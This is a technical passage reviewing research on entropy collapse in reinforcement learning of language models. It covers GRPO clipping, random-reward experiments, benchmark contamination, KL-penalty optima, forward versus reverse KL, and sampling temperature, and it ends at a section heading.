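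This result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. At the usual clipping limits of 0.2, the randomly initialised model almost never triggered the clip, evidently because its probabilities were changing very little, so the experiment used limits of 0.02 instead. If training barely changed the policy, entropy would stay flat whatever effect clipping has on a uniform distribution.

### Why entropy can rise without any clip

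*Exploration vs Exploitation* reports a similar reversal in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With random rewards, entropy fell steadily when the clip was on and rose when it was off. Cui and colleagues' formula predicts no change in either case. It omits the clip, which matters for the first result, and higher-order terms, which matter for the second.

The second-order effect arises because equal and opposite updates change entropy by different amounts. Suppose a context allows two tokens, and a random update raises or lowers the log-odds of the more likely one by 1 with equal probability. Real updates are far smaller, but a large one makes the asymmetry easy to see.

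| Probability of the likelier token | Entropy before | Entropy after a push up | Entropy after a push down | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.166 | 0.542 | 0.354 |

When two options are equally likely, any change in their probabilities lowers entropy, whichever option the random reward favors. When one option already has a probability of 0.9, a push towards balance adds more entropy than a push away from it removes.

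For one small unclipped update, *Exploration vs Exploitation* derives the expected change as

$$
\mathbb E[\Delta\mathcal H]\approx-\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi\,\eta^2,
\qquad
\Phi=1+(1-2\beta)\log\frac{\beta}{1-\beta},
$$

where $G$ is the group size, $\beta$ is the probability of one of two tokens, and this form of $\Phi$ applies to the two-token case. $\Phi$ is 1 at $\beta=0.5$ and about −0.76 at $\beta=0.9$. It changes sign at 0.824, so entropy rises on average if the likelier token starts above that probability and falls if it starts below.

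Park and colleagues checked the heavy-head assumption and found that a language model's next-token probabilities are lopsided in most contexts. The threshold of 0.824 doesn't apply exactly because real contexts have many possible next tokens, but sampling noise can plausibly explain why entropy rose without the clip. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct run with only the upper clip removed, the lower clip also pushed entropy up, so the two rises may have different causes.

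*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes the clip as a regulariser that keeps the policy close to its previous version. This could explain why entropy rises more slowly, but a limit that acted equally in both directions would not make entropy fall. Park and colleagues' decomposition, in which the two clips have unequal effects, explains the fall more directly.

The clip also stabilised training. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 within 100 steps of random-reward training. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

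### The dispute over accuracy

The accuracy results agree less than the entropy results. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (2025), Oertell, Zhan and colleagues argue that random rewards should leave average accuracy unchanged because the true gradient is zero. They compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RLOO and REBEL, which they classify as following the ordinary or natural policy gradient, kept accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correctness rewards. Under random rewards, accuracy changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, the older clipped algorithm from which GRPO derives. GRPO raised accuracy with one seed and lowered it with another.

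They also built a problem with two actions that were equally good on average and no language or memorised answers. GRPO tended to favour whichever action was more likely at the start, while an ordinary policy gradient did not. This supports the claim that GRPO can amplify existing tendencies without a signal from the reward.

| Study | Accuracy under random rewards | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
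| Shao and colleagues | Rose with clipping; no robust gain without it | Clipping amplifies useful habits |
| Oertell and colleagues | Rose or fell with GRPO; flat with RLOO and REBEL | Clipping and other shortcuts bias the update |
| *Exploration vs Exploitation* | Could fall with clipping; often rose without it | Stronger models lose less from random mislabelling |
| Park and colleagues | Not reported | Lower entropy changes how the model reasons |

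Differences in setup could explain some of the disagreement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens and used different training problems from Shao and colleagues, with half the batch size and a fifth of the learning rate. It also reports that its own prompt asked for the final answer in a box and that Shao and colleagues' prompt did not, but they describe using Qwen's standard system prompt, which includes that request. This matters because the model's starting accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt.

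*Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues that clipping is too weak to cause the gains. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and the paper calculates that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. But the unclipped part changes sign with the random reward, so it partly cancels over many updates, while a clipping bias can accumulate in one direction. If the noise in each update were 17 times as large as the bias, their accumulated effects would be equal after about $17^2$, or 289, updates. The paper's entropy results also show that such rare clipping can reverse the direction of training.

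A small bias can therefore matter, but it carries no information about correctness. It raises accuracy only if the behaviors it amplifies produce correct answers more often than the ones they replace, so the same clipping rule could improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's.

Park and colleagues suggest that random rewards mainly lower entropy, which may then influence reasoning. Lower entropy alone cannot explain the gains, because entropy also fell in Llama and OLMo models, where Shao and colleagues found little benefit. *Exploration vs Exploitation* provides more direct evidence by showing that accuracy could improve while entropy rose. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on harder competition problems, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. A model that becomes more confident in a wrong approach loses entropy without becoming more accurate.

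The paper's alternative explanation concerns how coin flips mislabel responses. In a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct, an accurate verifier gives the correct ones a combined advantage of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$, before division by the standard deviation. The paper calls the amount lost under random rewards the damage and shows that its average is

$$
\mathbb E[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.
$$

In a group of 16, the average damage is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Each figure equals the whole advantage that an accurate verifier would have supplied, so a strong model loses less because it had less signal to begin with. *Exploration vs Exploitation* concludes that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards, but on average these rewards remove the entire signal, however strong the model is.

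The calculation helps explain stability, but not why accuracy should rise on average. The variance of the damage falls from 1 with eight correct responses to about 0.44 with 14, which is consistent with the smoother accuracy curves of stronger models.

### Contaminated benchmarks

A model may also score higher because it has memorised the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in verifiers, reports that Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

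Results on newer problems fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME, Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model they used, correct rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and 4.5 points is little more than one problem on a 30-problem test.

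*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes that contamination explains the gains. In its experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved under random rewards, while the smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. But the paper acknowledges that the distilled Llama's base and teacher models also show contamination on MATH500, so the Llama result does not rule out memorization. The paper also argues that Qwen's earlier training data did not include the DeepScaleR training problems, but this does not address whether Qwen had seen the test problems.

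Clipping and contamination are compatible explanations. If clipping concentrates a policy on its most likely continuations, and one of those is a memorised solution, the model may recall that solution more reliably. An accuracy gain on a contaminated benchmark therefore can't show whether clipping reinforced a method for solving the problems or memorised solutions to them.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on both the starting model and the prompt. In experiments with OLMo-2 checkpoints, one checkpoint changed more than another when both trained on identical rollouts and random rewards. The effect of training on strings of random tokens also depended on whether they came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour that some chance updates then reinforce.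 This could produce gains in particular runs without clipping, but it does not by itself imply a gain in every run.

Part of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model prompted with a few worked examples. The 15-point gain from one opening sentence about Python shows how much a prompt can change the starting score.

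### From random rewards to ordinary training

The entropy experiments avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on whether an answer is correct or memorised. They show that clipping can narrow a policy without any learning signal. But the amount of narrowing under random rewards doesn't measure how much clipping contributes to narrowing when the reward is informative.

One reason is that coin-flip rewards produce more updates from easy problems. If a model solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 responses in a group are correct about 85% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing to the update. With coin-flip rewards, all 16 rewards match only about 0.003% of the time, so the same problem almost always produces an update that clipping can affect.

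An informative reward can also push the same tokens consistently in one direction, which may carry them past the clipping limits more often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that clipping usually affects less than 1% of tokens in ordinary GRPO training, and never more than 0.2% in its experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Clipping could therefore have a larger or smaller effect under correctness rewards, depending on the model, the problems and the number of updates per batch.

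## What the KL penalty and the sampling temperature do

The KL penalty limits how far a model can drift from its starting point over a whole run, whereas clipping limits how far it can move within a batch. Many developers leave the penalty out. Cui et al. and Jin et al. both trained without it, and their models lost most of their entropy, so its absence is an obvious possible cause. The policy that maximises the penalised reward determines what the penalty would have preserved.

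### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix a prompt and treat each possible answer $y$ as a single choice. With the usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, the objective is

$$
J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} .
$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

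$$
R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)-\lambda=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.
$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it cancels when we compare two answers:

$$
\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(R_A-R_B)/\beta}.
$$

Suppose the starting model gives correct answer A with probability 0.5, correct answer B with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer with probability 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$, the reward multiplies the weight of both correct answers by $e^{10}\approx 22{,}026$. After normalising, A has probability 90.9%, B has 9.1% and the wrong answer has 0.004%. A is still ten times as likely as B. A different $\beta$ would change the wrong answer's probability, but not this ratio.

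Without a KL penalty, every split between A and B has the same expected reward. Any positive penalty makes the original split the best. Dropping the penalty therefore removes the only term in the objective that favours keeping B.

That term is weak, however. A policy that always answers A has a divergence of $\ln 2\approx0.693$ from the starting model, compared with about 0.598 for the optimum. Losing B entirely therefore lowers the objective by only $0.095\beta$, or about 0.004 at the $\beta$ of 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The pull back towards B is also slow. Under a natural gradient, a deviation in $\log(p_A/p_B)$ shrinks by a fraction $\eta\beta$ at each step, while the reward raises the log-ratio of a correct answer to a wrong one by $\eta$. At $\beta=0.001$, restoring the ratio takes roughly a thousand times as many steps as learning to avoid the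 wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the KL penalty as opposing collapse but needing careful tuning to prevent it.

### A small bonus can choose the solution

The ratio changes when the correct answers earn slightly different rewards. Suppose B satisfies a formatting rule that earns an extra 0.01.

| $\beta$ | Factor in B's favour | A : B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 9.0 : 1 |
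| 0.04 | 1.28 | 7.8 : 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 3.7 : 1 |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 1 : 2,203 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the bonus has little effect. At $\beta=0.001$, it changes the odds from 10 to 1 in favor of A to more than 2,000 to 1 in favor of B. The two answers are equally likely when the bonus equals $\beta\ln10$, which is 0.0023 at the smaller $\beta$. A minor reward term can therefore determine which of two correct solutions the model almost always produces.

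GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, tested this kind of switch in a simulation. One answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference model, and the other had a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. By the formula, the switch should occur at $\beta=0.25/1.90\approx0.132$, and the preferred answer changed between the runs at $\beta=0.15$ and $\beta=0.10$. They also calculate that at $\beta=0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about $10^{43}$ times as likely as an alternative with the same probability under the reference model.

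With such ratios, an answer can keep some probability under the penalty and still be too rare to show up in a sample. In the last row of the table, A has a probability of about 0.05%, so a researcher who drew 100 responses would probably never see it. This weakens a common argument that the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, proves that the penalised optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse.

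GRPO can also amplify the bonus because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all eight responses are correct and four earn the bonus, the rewards are 1.01 and 1, and the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the bonus were 0.001, or if four responses were correct and four wrong. The formula for $\pi^*$ does not include this rescaling, so it can understate how strongly a small bonus affects a real run.

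### Reverse and forward KL

Some researchers blame the direction of the penalty. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's answers, while forward KL averages over the reference model's:

$$
D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} .
$$

According to a common rule of thumb, minimising reverse KL is mode-seeking, so a model may put most of its probability on one of several good answers. Minimising forward KL is mass-covering, so the model must give probability to all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* uses this rule to explain why GRPO concentrates on the first solution it finds.

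GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the rule doesn't carry over to penalised reinforcement learning. It describes models too simple to represent the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model can represent several peaks, so it can match a spread-out target in either direction. What matters is whether the target itself is spread out. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

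$$
\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-R(y)},
$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Applying both formulas to the earlier example gives the following probabilities.

| Answer | Starting model | Reverse KL, $\beta=0.1$, equal rewards | Forward KL, $\beta=0.1$, equal rewards | Reverse KL, $\beta=0.001$, bonus for B | Forward KL, $\beta=0.001$, bonus for B |
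|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 50% | 90.9% | 87.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| B (correct) | 5% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 99.95% | 95.0% |
| Wrong | 45% | 0.004% | 4.3% | about 0% | 0.04% |

With equal rewards, the forward and reverse KL penalties both preserve the 10:1 ratio. With the bonus and a weak penalty, both target distributions concentrate on B, although the forward penalty leaves A enough probability to appear in a sample of 100. The direction of the penalty affects how much the policy narrows, but neither direction guarantees diverse outputs.

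It can also be hard to tell which penalty a trainer has used. GRPO's usual estimate, $u-\log u-1$, has the reverse divergence as its average. But if the trainer differentiates the estimate while holding the sampled responses fixed, the average gradient of an on-policy step is

$$
\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[(1-u)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\nabla\log\pi(y),
$$

which is the gradient of the forward divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated forward KL by accident. Two runs whose developers both report a reverse penalty may therefore have different optima.

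### Does the objective itself explain collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is the natural result of solving the KL-penalised problem correctly. They support this with two cases, one in which the penalty is weak and the rewards are unequal, and one in which the rewards are equal but the starting probabilities are very unequal.

The first case explains a loss of variety. The second explains less, because the optimum only preserves an imbalance already in the starting model. They call a distribution multimodal when every high-reward answer has high probability, so the 10:1 split among correct answers isn't multimodal by their definition, either before or after training. With equal rewards, the formula explains why training doesn't make a rare correct answer common, but not why that answer would become rarer relative to the other correct one.

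In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across a range of KL penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model preferred, but at least one settled on 2. The optimum of the training objective can't explain that, because it never reverses the starting model's ranking of equally rewarded answers. A run could settle on 2 if chance in sampling put 2 ahead and training then drifted towards the leading answer.

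Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. From the responses whose reward passes a threshold, the trainer picks the one most likely under the reference model as an anchor, $z$. It then replaces the reward of every response $y$ above the threshold with

$$
\bar R(y)=R(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big).
$$

In the example, A is the anchor and B's reward rises to $1+0.1\ln10\approx1.23$. This offsets B's lower starting probability, so A and B are equally likely at the optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced both answers almost equally often and were about as accurate as ordinary training runs.

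For longer text, giving each response an equal probability still favors methods that can be worded in many ways. Long or awkwardly worded solutions also tend to have low probability under the reference model, so MARA raises their rewards too. On a creative-writing task with a learned reward model, the average number of distinct kinds of response was 4.0 before training, 4.0 after GRPO, 4.1 after MARA with a reverse KL penalty, and 4.6 after MARA with a forward KL penalty. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the forward-penalty result suggests an improvement.

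### Experiments that change the penalty

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared penalties in language models in *The Choice of Divergence* and reached a more favourable view of forward KL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries, using problems from the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, on a second SQL dataset called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics column averages pass@k, with $k$ between 8 and 64 depending on the benchmark.

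| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric divergence based on KL. On Bird, all three penalties preserved more coverage than training without one, and reverse and forward KL were almost equal. On the other datasets, forward KL did much better, and in mathematics the model with reverse KL did worse than the models with no penalty.

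These results suggest that dropping the usual KL penalty is not the only cause of the narrowing. Restoring reverse KL recovered only part of the lost coverage on Bird. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics, average pass@k fell from 55.1 to 51.8 without a penalty and to 49.6 with reverse KL. A stronger penalty might have preserved more, but on Bird they found that the model learned less well than with DAPO when the coefficient was above 0.02.

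The advantage of forward KL is harder to interpret, because the method changed more than the divergence. Before training, Li, Zhou and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem from the starting model. If at least six were correct, they moved the problem to a separate set and trained on a stored correct answer with the forward or Jensen–Shannon term. They trained on the remaining problems with the ordinary reward and no penalty. For a stored answer, the gradient of the forward term is $-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$, the same as in supervised learning on the starting model's own correct answers. The gain could come from training on these stored answers, from removing easy problems from reinforcement learning, or from the choice of divergence. Applying reverse KL to the same set of problems would help separate these explanations.

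Their results with α-divergences, which lie between the two KL directions, are closer to a controlled comparison. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, moving towards forward KL, pass@16 increased from 69.1 to 70.4 on Bird and from 80.1 to 83.6 on Spider. But all three $\alpha$ settings scored below reverse KL on Bird, so the trend doesn't establish that forward KL is generally better.

Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the narrowing to reverse KL's mode-seeking nature, which they say forces the policy towards a single solution. The formula for the optimum contradicts this when correct answers earn equal rewards. A better explanation may be how each penalty acts on an answer that has already become rare. Suppose B's probability has dropped from 0.05 to one in a million, and A has nearly all the rest. The average push on B's logit is

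$$
\beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)-\pi(B))\approx0.05\beta\quad\text{(forward)},
$$

$$
\beta\,\pi(B)\Big(D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\Big)\approx0.0000115\beta\quad\text{(reverse)}.
$$

The push from forward KL is more than 4,000 times as strong as the push from reverse KL, even though the two optima give B a similar share. The source of the samples also matters. Rollouts used to estimate the penalty from the current policy would almost never include B, whereas B can be stored as an answer from the starting model and used in every pass through the data. GX-Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about the optimum, and the method of Li, Zhou and colleagues could still preserve more coverage in practice.

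Other comparisons of forward and reverse KL disagree. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found a large advantage for forward KL, but its reference was a modified version of the current policy instead of the starting model. Such a penalty can protect rare tokens the policy still uses, but it can't restore a method the policy has already lost.

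### When a fixed penalty is too weak

Two solution methods rarely have exactly the same success rate, so unequal rewards are the more realistic case. Huang and colleagues prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot prevent concentration when the reward gap is large enough. For any small $\epsilon$, there is a threshold $C$ such that the best strategy has at least $1-\epsilon$ of the probability whenever the reward gap between the best and second-best strategies, divided by $\beta$, exceeds $C$. The theorem assumes the conditions of their earlier result on strategy concentration and treats each strategy's effective reward as constant.

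For reverse KL with two strategies, the threshold follows from the ratio formula. If the better strategy starts with a probability of 10%, its odds must grow by a factor of 891 to reach 99%, so $C=\ln891\approx6.8$. The required reward gap is $\beta C$, which is 0.27 at $\beta=0.04$ and 0.007 at $\beta=0.001$. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, the gap of 0.1 is large enough at $\beta=0.001$ but not at $\beta=0.04$, where the better strategy's probability would rise from 10% to about 57%.

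So the theorem shows that no single $\beta$ protects variety on every problem, but it doesn't show that a well-chosen $\beta$ always fails. It also covers cases in which concentration is useful, since the strategy with the higher reward wins. Huang and colleagues' experiments give more direct evidence of a problem, because KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties did not prevent a sudden loss of accuracy in their GRPO runs.

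The coefficient can change during training. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* recounts that the first work to train language models on human feedback set a target divergence, then raised $\beta$ when the policy exceeded it and lowered $\beta$ when the policy fell short, by at most 2% at a time. Such a controller limits how much the policy changes in total, but not which changes it makes. In the three-answer example, dropping B takes only 0.095 more divergence, which most targets would allow.

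ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, keeps a KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. If training fully optimized the objective before each replacement, the policy after $n$ rounds would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{nR/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would have the same target as one at $\beta=0.01$, and equally rewarded answers would keep their original relative probabilities. In practice, though, any drift in those probabilities before a replacement becomes part of the new reference, and the penalty then keeps the policy close to the narrower distribution. Good long-run results with this recipe therefore would not show that the penalty preserves the starting model's range of solutions.

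### Temperature during training

Changing the sampling temperature when testing a finished model changes its samples but not its weights. During training, temperature also affects which responses are used in each update, so it can change what the model learns.

In *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a theorem about REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each response's gradient by its reward. According to the theorem, sampling at a temperature above 1 raises entropy relative to sampling at 1, and sampling below 1 lowers it. They state the theorem informally and cite an earlier paper on AEPO, another method, for the proof.

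A single update shows how the effect arises. Let $q$ be the distribution after applying the temperature, and suppose the trainer samples from $q$ but computes gradients for the original policy $\pi$. The logit of answer $a$ then changes on average by

$$
\Delta z_a=\eta\Big(q_aR_a-\pi_a\sum_b q_bR_b\Big).
$$

If every answer is correct, the average change equals $\eta(q_a-\pi_a)$, so the policy $\pi$ moves towards the sampling distribution $q$. A temperature above 1 makes $q$ flatter than $\pi$, and a temperature below 1 makes it sharper. At a temperature of 1, $q$ equals $\pi$ and the average change is zero.

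The word "relative" in the theorem matters when some answers are wrong. The table shows the change in $\log(p_A/p_B)$, in units of $\eta$, for the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The values in the last column are calculated after subtracting the average reward, as in GRPO.

| Sampling temperature | Raw reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
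| 2 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.09 |

With the raw reward, a temperature of 2 nearly stops the drift towards A, and a temperature of 3 reverses it. Subtracting the average reward under $q$, $\bar R$, makes the change $\eta(q_A-q_B)(1-\bar R)$. A remains more likely than B at every finite temperature, so raising the temperature slows this drift but never reverses it.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether the benefit of a high temperature comes from sampling rarer responses or from the weight each response receives. They added a REINFORCE term to GRPO and varied both the temperature at which they sampled responses for that term and the distribution towards which they weighted the gradient.

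| Samples for the added term | Gradient weighted towards | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Collapsed |
| High temperature | High temperature | Maintained |
| Ordinary | High temperature | Maintained |
| High temperature | Ordinary | Collapsed |

Reweighting ordinary responses prevented collapse, but rarer responses alone did not. This suggests that the average direction of the update matters more than the novelty of individual samples. The weights are approximate because they correct each token separately instead of the whole response. The GRPO part used ordinary rollouts throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of simply raising GRPO's sampling temperature.

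Another comparison in the same paper comes closer. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the raw reward in the added term with GRPO's advantage but kept the high-temperature weights, entropy collapsed. This fits the calculation above. When every response in a group is correct, the raw reward still moves the policy towards the flatter distribution, but the advantages are all zero, so the term with the advantage has no effect.

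Their full method switches between a high and a low temperature in the weights to hold entropy near a target. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 55.8% across seven benchmarks, compared with 51.6% for GRPO. Raising the entropy target from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered the average to 52.4%. With Qwen3-4B, pass@128 rose from 83.3 to 86.7 on the 2024 AIME and from 76.7 to 80.0 on the 2025 AIME. Each gain is a single problem, and ordinary GRPO had already raised coverage above the starting model's on both tests.

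A fixed high temperature is therefore more likely to delay collapse under GRPO than to prevent it. *STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) describes a feedback loop consistent with this. As entropy falls, unlikely tokens appear in fewer rollouts, so fewer updates can raise their probability. The extra exploration from a high temperature also fades as the policy narrows. At a temperature of 1.5, the sampler draws the rarer of two tokens about 4.5% of the time if its underlying probability is 1%, but only 0.2% of the time if that probability has fallen to 0.01%.

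The loop doesn't explain why entropy starts to fall. Luo and colleagues prove that the effects of likely and unlikely tokens on entropy cancel on average when advantage is unrelated to probability. The initial fall therefore requires a positive covariance or some other source of bias, such as the clip.

To test whether a higher sampling temperature prevents entropy collapse or only delays it, an experiment would run GRPO for thousands of steps at several sampling temperatures, then measure every model's entropy at the same temperature. Measuring at different temperatures would be misleading, because temperature changes entropy even when the weights are identical. For example, a model that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1.5 has probabilities of 0.89 and 0.11 at a temperature of 1. Its entropy for that choice is 0.50 nats at the higher temperature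 and 0.35 nats at the lower one.

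## Whether falling entropy means lost solutions

Most of the experiments so far measured token entropy. Developers worry about low entropy mainly because they expect the model to have lost some ways of solving problems. Sometimes it has, but entropy can also fall because the model makes fewer mistakes or varies its wording less.

### Wording and method

Suppose a model has both kinds of variety from the earlier 500-token examples: an even choice between two methods, algebra and geometry, and fifty even choices between equivalent words. Let $Y$ be the text of a correct solution and $Z$ its method. Because the text determines the method, Yu and colleagues can split the entropy exactly:

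$$
H(Y)=H(Z)+\mathbb E_Z\big[H(Y\mid Z)\big].
$$

Here $H(Z)$ measures the variety of methods, and the other term measures the variety of wording within a method. The table shows two ways training could change this model, with entropy in nats (natural-log units).

| | Entropy of method | Entropy of wording | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 34.66 | 0.0707 |
| Drops geometry, keeps varied wording | 0 | 34.66 | 0.0693 |
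| Keeps both methods, fixes its wording | 0.69 | 0 | 0.0014 |

A model that stops using geometry loses only 2% of its token entropy, while one that keeps using both methods but always words each one the same way loses 98%. In the second case, the only entropy left is in the choice of method.

Fewer mistakes can also lower entropy. Yu and colleagues split average token entropy by whether the response succeeds:

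$$
\mathcal H_{\text{tok}}=p\,\mathcal H_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,\mathcal H_{\text{failure}},
$$

where $p$ is accuracy on the prompt. Suppose token entropy is 0.5 for failures, which usually have more of it, and 0.2 for successes. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, the average falls from 0.41 to 0.29, even if the model's successes and failures each remain as varied as before.

### Six training objectives compared

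The earlier comparison of six objectives by Yu and colleagues shows whether these distinctions matter in practice. They trained each model for one epoch on 8,000 problems, using GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which scales advantages according to entropy) or GTPO (which limits the entropy that negative updates add). They also measured each trained model's effective number of correct methods on a fixed set of 200 prompts, as a share of the starting model's number. A language model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and people audited how the solutions were sorted into methods. The pass@64 figures are for MATH500.

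| Objective | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: methods kept | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: methods kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 92.8 | 100 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 93.0 | 94.2 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 91.2 | 91.1 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 93.2 | 96.0 | Not reported | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 93.2 | 99.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 85.6 | 83.7 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

The best objective depended on the model size and the measure, and the objectives' performance rankings did not follow their final entropy. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO had the highest MATH500 accuracy when the model always chose its most likely token, but EP-GRPO and KL-Cov had higher pass@64.

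GTPO drove entropy almost to zero, yet MATH500 accuracy rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one. But GTPO also lost solutions, keeping the fewest methods and scoring the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. The 3B Clip-Cov model also finished with very low entropy, but it kept 96% of its methods and its pass@64 rose slightly.

Yu and colleagues define **harmful collapse** as a fall in the effective number of correct methods that coincides with lower coverage at large $k$ or worse performance outside the training distribution. Both GTPO runs meet this definition. The 3B GRPO run does not, at least on MATH500, because its pass@64 rose by 0.2 points even though it lost about 6% of its effective methods. Across objectives, models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 for 3B models and 1.00 for 7B models.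 Each correlation covers only five or six runs, each with a single random seed, and Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

The 7B Clip-Cov run's failure had little to do with losing solution methods. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, its MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2%. (The main results table gives 72.8% for the earlier checkpoint, so the exact size of the fall is unclear.) Responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every rollout failed, so most groups had no reward differences to learn from. Clip-Cov's constraint on updates also rarely activated, so little in training could reverse the decline. A developer could detect this failure from response length and the share of finished answers, without interpreting a change in entropy.

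### Letting a program identify the solution

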